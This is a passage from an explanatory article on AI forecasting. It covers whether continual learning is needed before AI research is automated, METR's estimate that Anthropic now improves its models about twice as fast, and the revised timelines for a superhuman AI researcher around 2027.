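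Others were more optimistic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was "not as difficult as it seems", according to Transformer. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, was doubtful. He thought a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own data from arbitrary new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and add what it learned without losing old knowledge. Agent-2 doesn't need all of this, because OpenBrain can choose many of its tasks and decide what goes into each update.

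With less than a month of 2026 left, Douglas's prediction has not come true in public. Patel's looks about right, but only if a research announcement counts as a release. Google's sleep framework is progress from a large developer, but Google has published results only for small models. Cursor gave customers an agent that learned from their reactions, under the name real-time RL. The start-up Engram wants to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights, according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, but this is an investor's description of the product, not a test result. No frontier developer has announced a general-purpose model whose weights learn from use, and in August Patel still wrote about continual learning as something to come.

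The clearest public progress has been in models that make better use of notes and context. So far, this fits Lambert's expectations better than Patel's, but it doesn't settle their disagreement, because learning a board game is much easier than learning a job.

People who train models also see the problem as gradual. Three of them appeared on *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* in September 2026 (Patel, 2026). Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, warned that supervised fine-tuning and distillation on the model's own answers lead to catastrophic forgetting after hundreds of small updates, as 张 reports in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese account of the discussion. RL preserves more because it changes the weights very little, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge. That would seriously limit an assistant that has to absorb a company's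 facts, but it matters less for a research agent, which can look facts up and mainly needs RL to make better decisions.

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, added that a model trained indefinitely from the same base eventually stops improving, so developers have to train a new one. The three speakers expected the interval between new models to shrink from three months to a week, then a day and eventually an hour. They thought continual learning would be solved once the interval reached an hour.

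Kokotajlo had explained *AI 2027* in similar terms in a comment on Patel's June essay. In the scenario, OpenBrain adds another round of fine-tuning every week, and eventually every day, with a growing share of data from real work. He called this "a janky unprincipled solution in early 2027", which gives way to something more elegant around mid-year. The Agent-2 of January 2027 therefore only has to benefit from frequent, rather crude updates. Patel's forecast of 2032 does not contradict this, because Agent-2 does not have to learn as a person does.

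### Can AI research be automated first?

Kokotajlo agreed with most of Patel's essay but gave even odds of humanlike learning by the end of 2028, about four years earlier than Patel did. He expected AI to surpass the best human programmers by early 2028 and then to speed up research on everything else, including continual learning. An advance that looked likely in 2032 could then arrive later in 2028.

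Patel had allowed about seven years from mid-2025, so a little over four years of normal progress would remain in early 2028. To fit that into the ten months or so that Kokotajlo's forecast allows, this acceleration would have to make research roughly five times as fast as usual. By comparison, METR recently found that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier.

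In December, Patel criticized the idea that automated AI researchers could come before continual learning. Supporters imagined a million copies of an "automated Ilya", named after Ilya Sutskever, working out how AI could learn from experience. Patel found it very implausible that systems lacking "the basic learning capabilities that children have" would solve a problem people had worked on for most of a century.

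One reader replied that the automated researchers would only have to speed up ordinary research. If AI wrote all the code and was fairly good at interpreting experiments, five to fifteen years of remaining work might take one to three, assuming a fivefold speedup. The reply succeeds against Patel's argument as he stated it, because inventors often build things that can do what the inventors cannot. AlphaGo's programmers could not play Go at its level, and a slow learner might discover a fast learning algorithm by running experiments and measuring the results. But this doesn't show that research would go five times as fast.

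Patel also pointed out that developers pay to train models to use spreadsheets, slides and web browsers, which he thought would make little sense if they expected their models to soon learn on the job or automate research. This is weak evidence, because a company that expects to automate AI research within two years may still want to sell a better spreadsheet assistant next quarter, particularly if it needs the revenue to pay for the research.

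The same reader suggested that a large group of AI agents could make up for the slow learning of each one. They would notice a missing skill, build practice tasks for it, train on them and update the model they all share. Suppose the model needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a skill, but 10,000 copies collect it in parallel. A skill that takes a person 30 days would then take

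30 × 1,000 / 10,000 = 3 days.

This is close to what OpenBrain does with Agent-2. The calculation assumes that every copy's experience is equally useful, but Patel's point about diminishing returns gives reason to doubt that. It also applies only to skills that many copies can practise. The reader's counterexample was winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars. Choosing which large training run a company should do next year presents some of the same difficulty.

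Greenblatt took a middle position. He shared Patel's rough date of 2032 for dramatic change, but thought AI would probably automate AI research before it matched the best people at learning from few examples. Developers could compensate for weaker learning with more practice tasks, more computation and far more data than any person sees. He also thought RL was closer to human learning than Patel allowed, since people often notice that something went well or badly and adjust, much as RL does. He thought the remaining gaps were that models learn less from each experience than people do and are worse at judging their own work when training rewards them for a good verdict.

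Patel has changed his mind and now thinks AI research can be automated first. In his essay of November 13, 2026, he expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects AI that at least matches the best experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. He has not withdrawn his claim about jobs. In his reply to critics eleven days later, he repeated that missing learning abilities limit how productive models are, but argued that being very good at AI research would be enough to remove this limitation. He thinks this is possible because software can measure many of the results AI researchers care about, such as pretraining loss.

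His change of mind is not proof, and others remain more sceptical. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, a rapid series of AI-driven improvements, will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

Continual learning could still matter for research judgement. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in the September debate that models' poor judgement still holds them back in research and engineering. O'Neill distinguished research with a clear goal that software can measure from open-ended science, in which nobody can specify the goal in advance. An agent can practise measurable research on thousands of tasks before release, then work with frozen weights. If people learn to do open-ended science mainly by watching their own projects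 succeed and fail over years, an agent may need to learn in a similar way. The feedback would then arrive too slowly for daily updates to help much.

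## Could research agents do without continuous training, or solve the problem themselves?

An AI company does not need an agent that learns on the job if each version can help build a better one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing "its own successor". The successor is a separate model, but the developer can train it on records of its predecessor's research, so it benefits from that research months later instead of the next morning. If that is good enough, a developer may never adopt daily updates. But AI that speeds up AI research could also speed up work on continual learning, which would make an agent like Agent-2 possible sooner. Both possibilities depend on how much AI already contributes to AI research, and the most detailed outside evidence is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic.

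### How METR measured the speed-up

METR worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that they worked from records and did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR runs on donations and took no payment from Anthropic, but it accepted free use of the company's models.

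The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen by about 29 points a year since then. That is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing this and other evidence, most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

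The estimate is fragile because the size of an index point depends on how hard the analyst thinks each test question is. Under other reasonable assumptions, METR got anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers brought the figure down to 1.4. To explain this drop, METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The tests are also running out of hard questions. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR's own evaluators (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

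Much of the acceleration is visible only in models that Anthropic has not released. With public models alone, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks one could argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement.)

Part of the change may also come from the switch to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. In data going back to 2023, Epoch AI found that these models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR's baseline period starts before Anthropic had any reasoning models, which makes the old rate look slower. But the switch was well under way by October 2025, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

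### How much of it is due to AI?

METR estimates that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this a guess. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks other factors that did not involve AI probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025.

Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and redacted most of the key evidence. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements and details of possible bottlenecks, among other things. Anthropic said it withheld the information because it could help other developers go faster. Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that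 both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

Anthropic described the speed-up from AI differently in the public and private versions of its risk report. In the public version, released in August, it wrote that the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private версion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

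### Did these models learn while they worked?

METR's published findings don't show whether the models had frozen weights. METR dated each unreleased model by the day most Anthropic employees got access to it, which suggests a series of separate models, each finished before staff started using it. Anthropic could still have updated a model after that date. METR saw internal measurements of pretraining and RL, so it may know the answer.

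Anthropic probably sped up using separate versions with frozen weights, since nothing public suggests otherwise. If so, a company can roughly double its pace on measurable tasks without continuous training. That would not prove that separate versions can fully automate research. According to METR, AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

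### From twice as fast to a superhuman researcher

Five days after METR published, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used its numbers to revise the AI Futures Project's forecasts. They estimate that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it was historically. Simple arithmetic gives about the same result. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra speed, the part due to AI is

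1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72.

With METR's lower figure of 1.4, it would be only 1.32, and with 3 it would be 2.6.

In *AI 2027*, AI-driven acceleration reaches 1.7 in roughly April 2027, when OpenBrain has been updating Agent-2 daily since January. If the estimate for Anthropic is right, the company reached that acceleration earlier, apparently without a model updated this way.

Lifland and colleagues now all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it even odds of arriving before 2029. They used six methods:

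| Method | Forecast arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste (its judgement about which experiments are worth running) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
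| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Sometime in 2027 |
| The project's full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold acceleration now | February 2027 |

The agreement between these forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, because several start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures, and an error in either would affect several forecasts at once. Davidson's model also assumes that AI can keep accelerating its own software progress without more hardware, which is one of the main points in dispute.

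None of the six methods has an input for continuous training, so the forecast would be the same whether a superhuman researcher came as a separate release or as an agent that never stops learning. Continuous training could still matter indirectly, because a trend continues only if developers keep finding new ways to improve their models, and learning from daily work might be one they need. But a forecast that AI will automate research in 2027 is not evidence that developers will train an agent daily that year.

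### In February, the scenario looked too fast

The same group had reached a very different conclusion nine months earlier. In its February 2026 review, the AI Futures Project found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*. For example, the scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score by then was only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

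The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI go from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the same events would come 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. The project then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In July, it raised its estimate of the pace from 65% to about 75% based on newer data.

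The February and November findings do not strictly contradict each other, because they measure different things. The 65% averages benchmarks, revenue, company valuations and computing power, while the 1.7 measures only how much AI speeds up AI research. However, the February review had also put that speed-up behind schedule, so reaching 1.7 by November would have required a very fast rise. Lifland and colleagues tested their full model with an acceleration of 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November, which means the extra speed from AI grew from 20% to 70% in six months.

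Two data points fit almost any trend, so forecasts based on them aren't very reliable. If the extra speed rises by another 50 percentage points over the next six months, progress will be 2.2 times as fast as normal in May 2027. If it multiplies by 3.5 again, progress will be 3.45 times as fast.

The forecasters' own record is another reason for caution. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. In August the forecasters' timelines shortened only slightly, and even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November. A forecast that moves this much on one partly redacted assessment could easily move again.

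### How much faster are the researchers themselves?

Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling each researcher's work. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three to double the total from two to four, so they must improve three times as fast. If algorithms originally contributed two-thirds of the progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

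Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and experiments. In the simple model that Cotra uses, the rate of discovery is

R = √(L × C),

where L is labour and C is the computing power available for experiments. If C stays the same, tripling R requires nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for a range of two to three, which gives four to nine times as much labour, and then raises the figure to about ten because good ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. She calls this very uncertain. By informal self-report, Anthropic's staff put their speed-up from internal models at about twelve.

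The match between ten and twelve is weak support for either number. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that a staff survey provided little information because of its small sample, its coarse questions and their framing. Earlier METR research had also shown that people struggle to estimate such speed-ups accurately. In April, when Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that a true fourfold gain was very unlikely. Such a gain would have to be as useful as four hours of work for every hour worked, including time spent in meetings and thinking.

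Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions, but it overstates productivity gains if agents write longer programs to do the same job. Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code as they did in earlier years. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated in July that this implies coding agents alone make researchers more than twice as fast, provided that each line is as useful and concise as before. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

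Cotra's model also gives a rough test of whether daily training would be worthwhile. Small experiments suggest it might add 18% to 29% to the GPU time of a developer already running research agents. With a fixed number of GPUs, the developer would have less computing power left for research. Because L and C count equally in the formula, the agents would have to do 18% to 29% more useful work to compensate. That is a modest requirement if daily training works at all, but the extra work must be in addition to any gain from releasing the next ordinary version a few weeks later.

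### Could AI help make continuous training work?

At 1.7 times the normal pace, the thirteen months to the end of 2027 would contain about 22 months of ordinary progress. If reliable continuous training were 36 months away at the normal pace, developers would not reach it in time unless progress accelerated further. If the pace soon doubled again, to 3.4 times normal, those thirteen months would contain about 44 months of ordinary progress, which would be enough. These figures assume that research on continual learning speeds up as much as AI progress in general, which nobody has measured.

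There is some reason to expect research on continuous training to speed up more than average, because software can measure forgetting by testing a model on old tasks after each update. An agent can therefore try thousands of replay schedules or step sizes and keep what works. Getting a method that works with 8 billion weights to work with a trillion is harder, because each test then takes much more computing power. In Cotra's model, computing power already limits a company with plenty of AI labour.

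In the September debate on his podcast, two months before METR published its estimate, Patel asked for the most likely technical reason the world might still lack superintelligence in 2036. Beren Millidge of Zyphra described a scenario in which continual learning is still unsolved and AI excels at everything developers turn into a benchmark or practice task, but never transfers those skills to the real world. He thought this unlikely because RL already produces some of the generalisation needed.

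John Schulman, now chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, described a cycle in which each new model amazes people and then starts to feel dumb after a month or so. He thought the cycle might repeat more often than people expect, because research is repeatedly held up by whatever the model does worst. He said a model that writes far more code than a person "doesn't make you 100X more productive". METR's later estimate fits this quite well, since Cotra calculates that a tenfold gain in labour only doubles the pace of progress.

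Charlie O'Neill of Baseten thinks that whether research agents could solve the problem themselves depends on how far the current recipe, a transformer (the standard design for language models) trained with RL, is from the best learner that could run on a chip. If much better learners are possible, automated researchers have something valuable to find, which might well be a system that learns continually. If the current recipe is already close to the best, even hundreds of thousands of automated researchers would run into the same limits as human researchers.

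The speakers expected continual learning to arrive once developers can produce a new model every hour. If they are right, it will result from ever faster ordinary releases, and developers will not have to solve it before they automate research. Anthropic is vaguer about when it will get that far. Its June timeline gives the date "20XX?" for "Closing the loop", the stage after today's autonomous agents, when Claude might continuously improve future versions of itself.

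Even very capable AI researchers could not speed up every part of the work. They could design a method for daily updates in an afternoon and try it on short tasks overnight. But a developer would have to run an agent for two months to find out whether it still does five-day research projects well after sixty daily updates, each based on the previous day's real work.
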